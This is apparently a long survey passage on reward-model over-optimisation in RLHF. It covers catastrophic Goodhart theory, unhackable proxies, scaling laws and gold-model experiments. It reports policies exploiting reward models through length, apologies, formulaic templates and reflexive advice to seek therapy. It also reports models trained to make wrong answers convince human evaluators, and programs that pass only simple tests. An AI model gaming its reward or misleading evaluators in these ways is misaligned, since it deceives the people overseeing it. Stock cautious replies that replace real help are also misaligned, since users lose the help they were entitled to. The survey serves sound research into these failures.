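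The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a very high score t, and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain. The relative probabilities of the answers within each group, above and below t, stay the same. The rare answers then add at least t × c/t = c to the average. If p is their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / p)

Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and the desired gain is 10. With t at 1,000, the policy raises the probability of answers scoring above t from one in a billion to one in 100, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. With t at 100,000, the policy gives answers above t one time in 10,000, and the divergence is 0.0024 nats. The gain is at least 10 points in both cases, so the developer can make the divergence as small as desired by choosing a higher t.

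With light tails, the same method requires a larger KL divergence. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t), the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it would be about 5,000 nats at t = 1,000.

If true reward has a light tail, a policy that barely differs from the reference model cannot have a much higher true reward. A drift of 0.0024 nats can raise a normally distributed true reward by at most 0.07 standard deviations. Such a policy can therefore have a very high proxy reward and almost no gain in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". Their theorem does not require the errors to be independent of quality. It applies to language models because the reward depends only on the complete answer, and one can always choose token probabilities that give complete answers the desired probabilities.

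The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary KL-penalised training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case true reward may still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting the penalty. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

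Heavy-tailed errors can also cause over-optimisation when a developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold. Moderate selection improves average quality, but Kwa and colleagues show that, as the threshold rises, the average eventually falls back to that of the reference model if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that, among the top scores, higher scores go with lower quality if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has. Independent noise can therefore cause over-optimisation, but only if it is very different from the normally distributed noise of the simplest model.

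If errors are independent of quality, this kind of selection cannot push average quality below its starting point, because a better answer always has a greater chance of passing the threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in which average quality falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, but this requires errors that depend on quality.

### Why light tails and independence are safe

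The formula for the best policy explains why independent errors with light tails are much less dangerous. That formula multiplies each answer's probability by exp(proxy/λ), which equals

exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ)

If the error X is independent of quality, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The average true reward is then the same as if developers had optimised true reward itself with the same λ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average grows without limit as λ approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

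Noise still increases the KL divergence needed for a given true gain, because the policy also shifts towards outputs that the reward overrates by chance. When quality and noise both have a variance of 1, a true gain of 2 requires 4 nats, compared with 2 nats without noise. The argument also requires the average of exp(X/λ) to be finite. This average is always finite for normal errors but infinite at every λ for heavy-tailed errors, in which case the formula for the best policy no longer works.

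Independence is the harder condition to meet. In the example with three answers, the score was too high only for the worst one, so the error depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues also show that unbiased scores at every level of quality are not enough. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of the average, and scores all other answers perfectly. Its scores are unbiased at every level of quality, and none of the errors has a heavy tail. But very high scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large errors, because outstanding answers are much rarer. The average quality of the selected answers cannot rise far above the middling range, however strict the selection.

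Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed. Answers with large scoring errors may have features, such as excessive length, that raise the score but make the answer worse. They also allow that the decline could instead have occurred because the errors of OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails.

A KL limit cannot correct either problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge, because it restricts how far the policy can optimise a wrong score but does not correct the score. This is fair, although in the three-answer example a suitable limit achieved nearly all of the available improvement.

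### Rewards that nobody can hack

A more ambitious solution would be a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They prove that across all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One gives every policy the same average reward, so it is useless. The other ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

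Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail this test. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the best answer 45 per cent of the time and the worst answer 55 per cent of the time has a higher proxy reward, 1.35, but a lower true reward, 0.9. The proxy exaggerates the best answer's advantage over the middle one enough to outweigh the risk of getting the worst answer. For a single prompt, the proxy avoids all such reversals only if it equals the true reward apart from its zero point and scale.

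Considering only policies that already score well does not help, because the same result holds for any set of policies that contains every small variation on at least one of its members. Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor identical to the true reward in how it ranks them. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth twice as much.

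A language model can vary its probabilities continuously, so the strict result applies to it and its reward model is almost certainly hackable. The definition counts any possible reversal, whether or not training would encounter it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict and that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. In the example with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, a policy that fully maximised the proxy would always give the answer with the highest true reward. The result still means that the reward alone cannot guarantee safety, so developers have to limit the policy or the amount of optimisation, or check the finished model.

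### How much optimisation the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should make smaller errors and therefore tolerate more optimisation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for this relationship. It considers a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and a KL budget of K nats. The reference model contains no information about which answers are better.

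Under these assumptions, no method of using the comparisons can achieve an average true gain above

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof establishes two separate limits, and the smaller one applies. One comes from the KL budget. For any λ, the KL-penalised objective can never exceed λ log Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(reward/λ). If rewards are normal and measured from their mean, λ log Z equals σ²/(2λ). A policy that uses K nats therefore satisfies

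gain ≤ λK + σ²/(2λ)

The bound holds for every λ and is tightest at λ = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and a budget of 8 nats, for example, the best λ is 0.25 and the gain is at most 4. The earlier figure of 0.07 standard deviations for a drift of 0.0024 nats comes from the same formula.

The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. On average, about 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. Even a developer who knew their true rewards exactly could do no better than choose the best of them, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

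The second limit rises extremely slowly with pM, the effective number of comparisons for a prompt. The gain can be at most 3.9σ when pM is 1,000 and 5.4σ when it is a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38 per cent. Doubling the limit from 3.9σ would take about eight trillion effective comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM), or by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation without further benefit. The rule can guide adjustments to a budget as data grows, but it can't determine the right budget by itself because nobody knows p for a real collection of prompts.

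They also show that the bound is nearly achievable. In their construction, the developer selects about √(2M) answers and compares every pair to learn their full ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked answer among those that suit the prompt, or among a random sample of them if the KL budget is small. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound, even when labellers' choices are noisy.

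The formula levels off at high K but never falls, so it does not explain why true reward would decline. The proxy in the construction assigns each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising this proxy is harmless because its average always equals the expected true reward. True reward can decline only if the reward model makes worse use of its data than this ideal proxy does.

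The assumptions also leave out much of what a real reward model learns. Because the true rewards are assumed to be independent, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, however similar. But a neural network can learn from a few thousand comparisons that clear explanations are better, and apply this to answers nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well data from one prompt carries over to others, but a single number can hardly represent that process.

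Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula with real language models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller proxy models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the largest average gain as measured by the gold model.

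The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2 per cent of the variation between ten training sizes, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. The fit remained good when an approximation to the best KL-penalised policy replaced best-of-n, and when random noise changed 33.6 per cent of the preference labels.

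The results strongly support slow growth, but they do not establish that it follows the square root of log M rather than log M. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the predicted square-root curve. The square-root curve fitted significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Each fit had two adjustable constants, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain.

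The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so the number of prompts and the number of comparisons rose together. A developer cannot tell from it whether to collect more comparisons on existing prompts or to find new prompts. Aouad and colleagues also did not test the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

### Whether real errors fit the assumptions

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold. The important assumptions here concern errors in the scores, which are very hard to observe because measuring them requires knowing each answer's true reward. Researchers can easily measure the distribution of the scores, but this is only indirect evidence about the errors.

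Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched automatically for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have drifted by more than 13 nats and raised its average score by only about 0.02, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large increase in score for little drift.

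*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models often appear to have light tails on familiar kinds of prompt. Its experiments had to alter the reward to produce heavy tails. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore mathematically possible, but there is little sign of it so far in ordinary reward models.

This evidence has limits. A sample of 16,000 answers will almost certainly miss a kind of answer that the reference model gives one time in a billion, yet strong optimisation can make such an answer common. The automatic search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. A reward model that accepts texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. The practical question is whether its largest errors are big enough to matter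 at the amount of optimisation that developers use.

According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), the tails of the errors determine what happens in best-of-n as n grows without limit, while failures at a practical n depend on how well the highest scores match the quality of the answers that receive them. This suggests that developers would learn more from checking their highest-scoring answers than from measuring average accuracy.

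The assumption that true rewards are normally distributed is also only approximate. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold model's scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. Their formula for peak gains still fitted well, so it may not depend much on the exact distribution. But they could test it only because they treated the gold model's scores as the true rewards, which let them measure the error in every proxy score.

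## Experiments in which a second reward model stands in for people

To find where true reward stops rising, researchers have to measure it repeatedly during training, which is very expensive with human judges. Measuring a win rate to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 2,400 comparisons. Following eight reward models through 20 stages of training would therefore take nearly 400,000 comparisons, and the differences between neighbouring stages may be smaller than two points.

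In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of collecting human judgements by using a large reward model in place of people. In their experiments, this model's scores are the true reward by definition, so the researchers could measure the true reward at every stage with only some computing.

### How the simulation works

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The experiment had four steps:

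1. A policy fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10 per cent for testing.
3. Smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons as a reward model normally learns from labellers' choices.
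4. PPO or best-of-n optimised the answers against a proxy, and the gold model scored the results.

With both methods, the average gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Scores on individual prompts were more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from 10 answers, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it had 100 answers to choose from, it chose a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

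### Formulas for the rise and fall

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. After trying several formulas, Gao and colleagues found that these two fitted the average gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fit the constants α and β separately for each method, and the values may differ between reward models. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. The researchers attribute the β term mostly to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those in its training data.

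The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β exp(α/β − 1)

The following example uses invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

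| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | Below 0 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 200 | 14.1 | Below 0 | 0.99 |
| 403 | 20.1 | Below 0 | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n reaches its peak at about 1,400 answers per prompt, but 16 answers provide 79 per cent of the peak gain. The whole gain would disappear only at about 200 billion answers. A developer who uses best-of-n at a practical scale might therefore never see much of the decline, whereas reinforcement learning can pass its peak by running for longer.

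The experiments also showed that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same gain. KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but in PPO without a KL penalty it grew with about the square of the number of training steps. A KL limit that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

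Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. This is a modest extrapolation in terms of d, which increased only from 2.4 to 3.2. They fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each curve and used it to predict the rest, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. That formula also gives an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training.

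The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. This limits the results' usefulness to developers, who in ordinary RLHF can cheaply track only the proxy score.

### What changes the peak

Larger reward models made optimisation safer and more productive. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 would double the peak gain to 3.0 and move the peak from 55 nats to 403. A small error in estimating β would therefore cause a large error in the predicted stopping point, so the formula is more useful for describing trends than for deciding when to stop.

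More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of all sizes predicted preferences little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than collecting new ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after a single pass through 8,000. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach the threshold. The researchers warn that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to their set-up.

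The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is reassuring for developers who fear that a more capable policy will find a reward model's errors sooner, but the experiment compared only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

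Developers include a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation. In these experiments, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve its gold score at that divergence. It affected the gold score only by making training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

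The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests an advantage in collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose developers retrain the reward model at regular intervals, dividing the distance d into k equal rounds, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented example, splitting the distance at the peak into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.48 to 3.53. Gao and colleagues derived the formula behind this calculation but did not test it, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

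### An earlier test with human preference data

A few months before, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had looked for over-optimisation without a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against one reward model and scored the answers with the other. The method resembles the usual practice of testing a model on data it was not trained on.

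The two reward models' scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training began to give higher scores than the other. By then the policy had begun to exploit errors that the other reward model did not share. The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust. When small policies were trained against equally small reward models, the largest reward model eventually gave their answers low scores.

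This test uses real human judgements, but it can detect only errors that differ between the halves. If labellers in both halves favoured confident answers regardless of accuracy, both reward models would learn to do the same, and their scores would agree while the answers became less accurate. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two reward models may fail in the same way. So although the gap between their scores is evidence of over-optimisation, its absence would not have shown that training was safe.

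They also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This is because the divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy, since it is at its minimum, zero, when the policy has not changed. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, since nobody has yet optimised the policy for it and so it does not start at a maximum. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote their formulas in terms of d, and the same square root appears in the limit that Aouad and colleagues later derived for a given KL budget.

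The relation and its explanation are about the reward model's score. In the formulas for the gold score, β measures how far true reward deviates from this straight line.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of a gold reward model, GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than human-written ones.

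The win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a weak penalty, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made the summaries worse. IPO was less prone to this than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates about twice as well as a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but only about as well as a quadratic curve in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n. The later results therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than they support either formula.

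Policy size also mattered in these experiments, whereas it had made little difference in the earlier ones. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and began to over-optimise almost at once. The two findings may be compatible. In DPO the policy's own probabilities imply the reward, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model, and the earlier experiments had found small reward models easier to over-optimise.

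The cause must be partly different, because DPO has no fixed reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons leave the policy's behaviour largely undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one judgement that A is better than B and one that B is better than A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probabilities. A policy that gives A and B 50 per cent each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1 per cent each and C 98 per cent, although nobody has judged C. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

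### What policies exploit

The best-known weakness of reward models is that they can easily come to favour long answers, because length is much easier to recognise than accuracy. In the InstructGPT setting, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the reward implied by a policy trained with DPO. Length predicted the reward much better for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and better under a tight KL limit than under a loose one. Models with little capacity, or little freedom to change, apparently rely more on simple features. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the policy could exploit.

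*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. The policy came to apologise persistently, which raised its score, and training collapsed. The researchers do not explain where the error came from, but apologies may well have accompanied good answers in the training comparisons, for instance when a user had pointed out a mistake. The paper gives no measurements, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

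Even a small bonus for apologies could have this effect. Under the best KL-penalised policy at λ = 0.1, an undeserved half-point of reward would multiply by about 150 the probability of an apologetic answer relative to an equally good one without an apology.

Anthropic's early assistants had a similar problem with caution. Bai and colleagues found that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For harmful requests, workers had been asked to choose the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but little of what a thoughtful response would look like, and a stock reply was enough for a high score. The policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the human data while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary, so they were over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness.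 Using more prompts that called for helpfulness partly solved the problem.

Fixing one flaw in a reward can expose another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that writes criticisms of an answer and was trained with reinforcement learning to match human criticisms. When it was rewarded for the share of human criticisms it reproduced, it wrote far too many. The training reward rose, but performance on benchmarks fell. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised unmatched criticisms. After longer training, the model repeated the same criticism many times, and the reward for its criticisms rose while the reward for the outcome fell. The researchers then had the judge check for repetition first.

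Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list excessive length, politeness and formatting among the features that policies commonly exploit. They argue that these features survive when training compresses many human standards into a single score, and that a policy can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning. In the examples above, too, the exploited feature was easy to produce for almost any prompt.

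### Whether benchmark scores predict robustness

Developers want to know how a reward model will behave before they use computing power to train against it. They usually test it on a benchmark, in which it scores several answers whose relative quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give the highest score to the only correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

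The best reward model in the comparison averaged 84.1 per cent, but its scores ranged from 98.4 per cent at recognising relevant answers to 66.3 per cent at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Several other leading models scored below 45 per cent on precise instructions.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-n well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the tests was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark, also found that reward models with higher scores chose better answers in programming and mathematics.

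The benchmark was a much weaker guide to results with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models. Policies trained against reward models with very low benchmark scores did poorly, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 per cent produced similarly good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had been developed from different versions of a language model, or when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompt. In these cases, some reward models with top benchmark scores failed to improve the policy at all.

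Neither experiment measured robustness to strong optimisation. Choosing the best of 16 answers moves the policy by only 1.8 nats. For PPO, the researchers reported the best result from any stage of training, so a reward model whose policy peaked and then collapsed would have looked as good as one whose policy stayed at its peak.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found an even less encouraging relationship for the original RewardBench, an older and easier benchmark. They used nine leading reward models to create training data for DPO, trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set, and collected 12,190 public votes on the results. Reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to produce less popular models. Four of the nine produced models that scored slightly below the original model, although the differences were within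 the margin of error. Because the researchers had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, the result shows only that the benchmark could not separate the leaders. It could still have been useful for identifying bad reward models.

A reward model's accuracy at predicting individual human choices was a better guide, especially its accuracy on the kinds of prompt it handled worst. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area, even when its average accuracy is high. They tested only nine reward models and one training method, so this is plausible but not established.

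Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on test comparisons were equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. But their reward models all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model. Benchmarks compare reward models with different origins, which may make different mistakes even when they are equally accurate. In the DPO experiments, too, there was no clear relationship among models of the same size between how accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted preferences and how good its summaries were.

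### Blind spots in the gold model

A gold model is still a reward model, and its errors count as the truth in the simulation. For example, from 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy selected one that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". The experiment therefore recorded an improvement, although a person who knows the riddle would surely disagree.

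The gold model and its proxies also all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make the same mistakes. If both a proxy and the gold model overvalue length, padding a response will raise its gold score. Real over-optimisation could then begin earlier than the curves suggest. Reward-model ensembles have a similar limitation, because combining several reward models cannot correct an error they all share.

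The labels were also unusually consistent. They always favoured the answer that the gold model scored higher, whereas human labellers often disagree. A proxy trained on the same number of human comparisons would probably be less accurate.

One weakness could instead exaggerate the decline. As optimisation continues, the policy's answers differ increasingly from those used to train the gold model, so the gold scores become less reliable just where the decline appears. Some of the fall could come from the gold model undervaluing unfamiliar but acceptable answers. The simulation alone cannot show which errors matter more. Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not transfer to real training, and that their setup leaves out any difference between labellers' choices and what people actually want.

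Later experiments have removed some of these doubts by using a different judge. GPT-4 was not closely related to the reward models, and its ratings showed the same rise and fall under DPO, though it is still a language model with its own preferences. Programming tasks allow a better check because unit tests can determine whether an answer works. Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers to each prompt from four language models and had reward models choose from increasing numbers of them. On a set of Python tasks, many reward models chose worse programs when they had more to choose from. Choosing from 32 answers is a drift of only 2.5 nats, so the decline began well within the range that developers use.

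Programming may be an especially hard case for reward models trained on general preferences. Given one working and one faulty program, several of the models tested picked the working one only about half the time. A baseline that favours longer answers was right in 31 per cent of pairs, so preferring length was harmful on these tasks. Unit tests check only whether a program works, and most requests to a chatbot have no equivalent test.

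## Experiments with human judges

A learned reward can fail because the reward model predicts people's judgements incorrectly, as in the game of Pong, or because people misjudge what they see, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. When people misjudge answers, a reward model that correctly predicts their choices will reward the answers they wrongly prefer.

Measuring human approval during training helps to tell these failures apart. If approval falls while the reward model's score rises, the reward model is predicting people's preferences wrongly. If approval rises but an independent check finds no improvement, the answers have become more convincing without becoming better. Larger reward models and more comparisons can reduce the prediction errors, but they don't correct people's own mistakes, which the reward model just learns to predict more accurately.

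### Summaries under increasing optimisation

In a 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Hurried labellers had rewarded copying in OpenAI's earlier work, so the company took more care with labelling this time. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. Before seeing a post, labellers read each summary on its own and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

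The project produced 64,832 comparisons. On a sample of them, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

Labellers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The larger RLHF model reached 70 per cent, or 65 per cent after a correction for its longer summaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervised training, because collecting labellers' preferences for RLHF took thousands of hours of their time and OpenAI could not afford to spend as much on better demonstrations. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced RLHF's gains with an openly published set-up and found that they grew with model size.

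To see how far they could optimise against the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores correlated negatively with human preference. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as a human-written summary at the 99th percentile. Quality therefore peaked near the top of the range of human-written summaries, and the reward model presumably had few examples above that range to learn from.

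The most heavily optimised policy was 250 nats from its reference model. For a post by a man who wondered if he was too old to start gymnastics, it wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by misspelt complaints and a crude plea for change. It used nearly the same formula for posts about a broken fridge and a dispute over rent. A reader could still tell roughly what each post was about, but optimisation had evidently produced a template that scored well for almost any post.

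Nobody would release such a model, and the policies that produced the study's main results had drifted only 14 and 18 nats. But drift can be very sensitive to the KL penalty. In one series of training runs, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the drift from 3.8 to 19 nats.

Labellers could easily see that the over-optimised summaries were bad, so the fault lay with the reward model. Even the final version differed from human judgement in some respects. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. Still, the learned reward was a better target than the ROUGE formula. When the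 researchers used best-of-n to raise ROUGE scores instead, human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. They needed tasks with known answers, so they chose programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each and reading questions about long passages. One model with 7 billion parameters picked one of two answers to each reading question and argued for it, and another of the same size wrote a program for each programming problem.

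The researchers used PPO with three rewards. One reward model for the reading task was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest unit tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

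The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers to 250 reading questions and 10 students to judge answers to 250 programming questions. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
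|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' accuracy barely changed, so the rise in approval did not reflect better answers. With the reward model trained on similar arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

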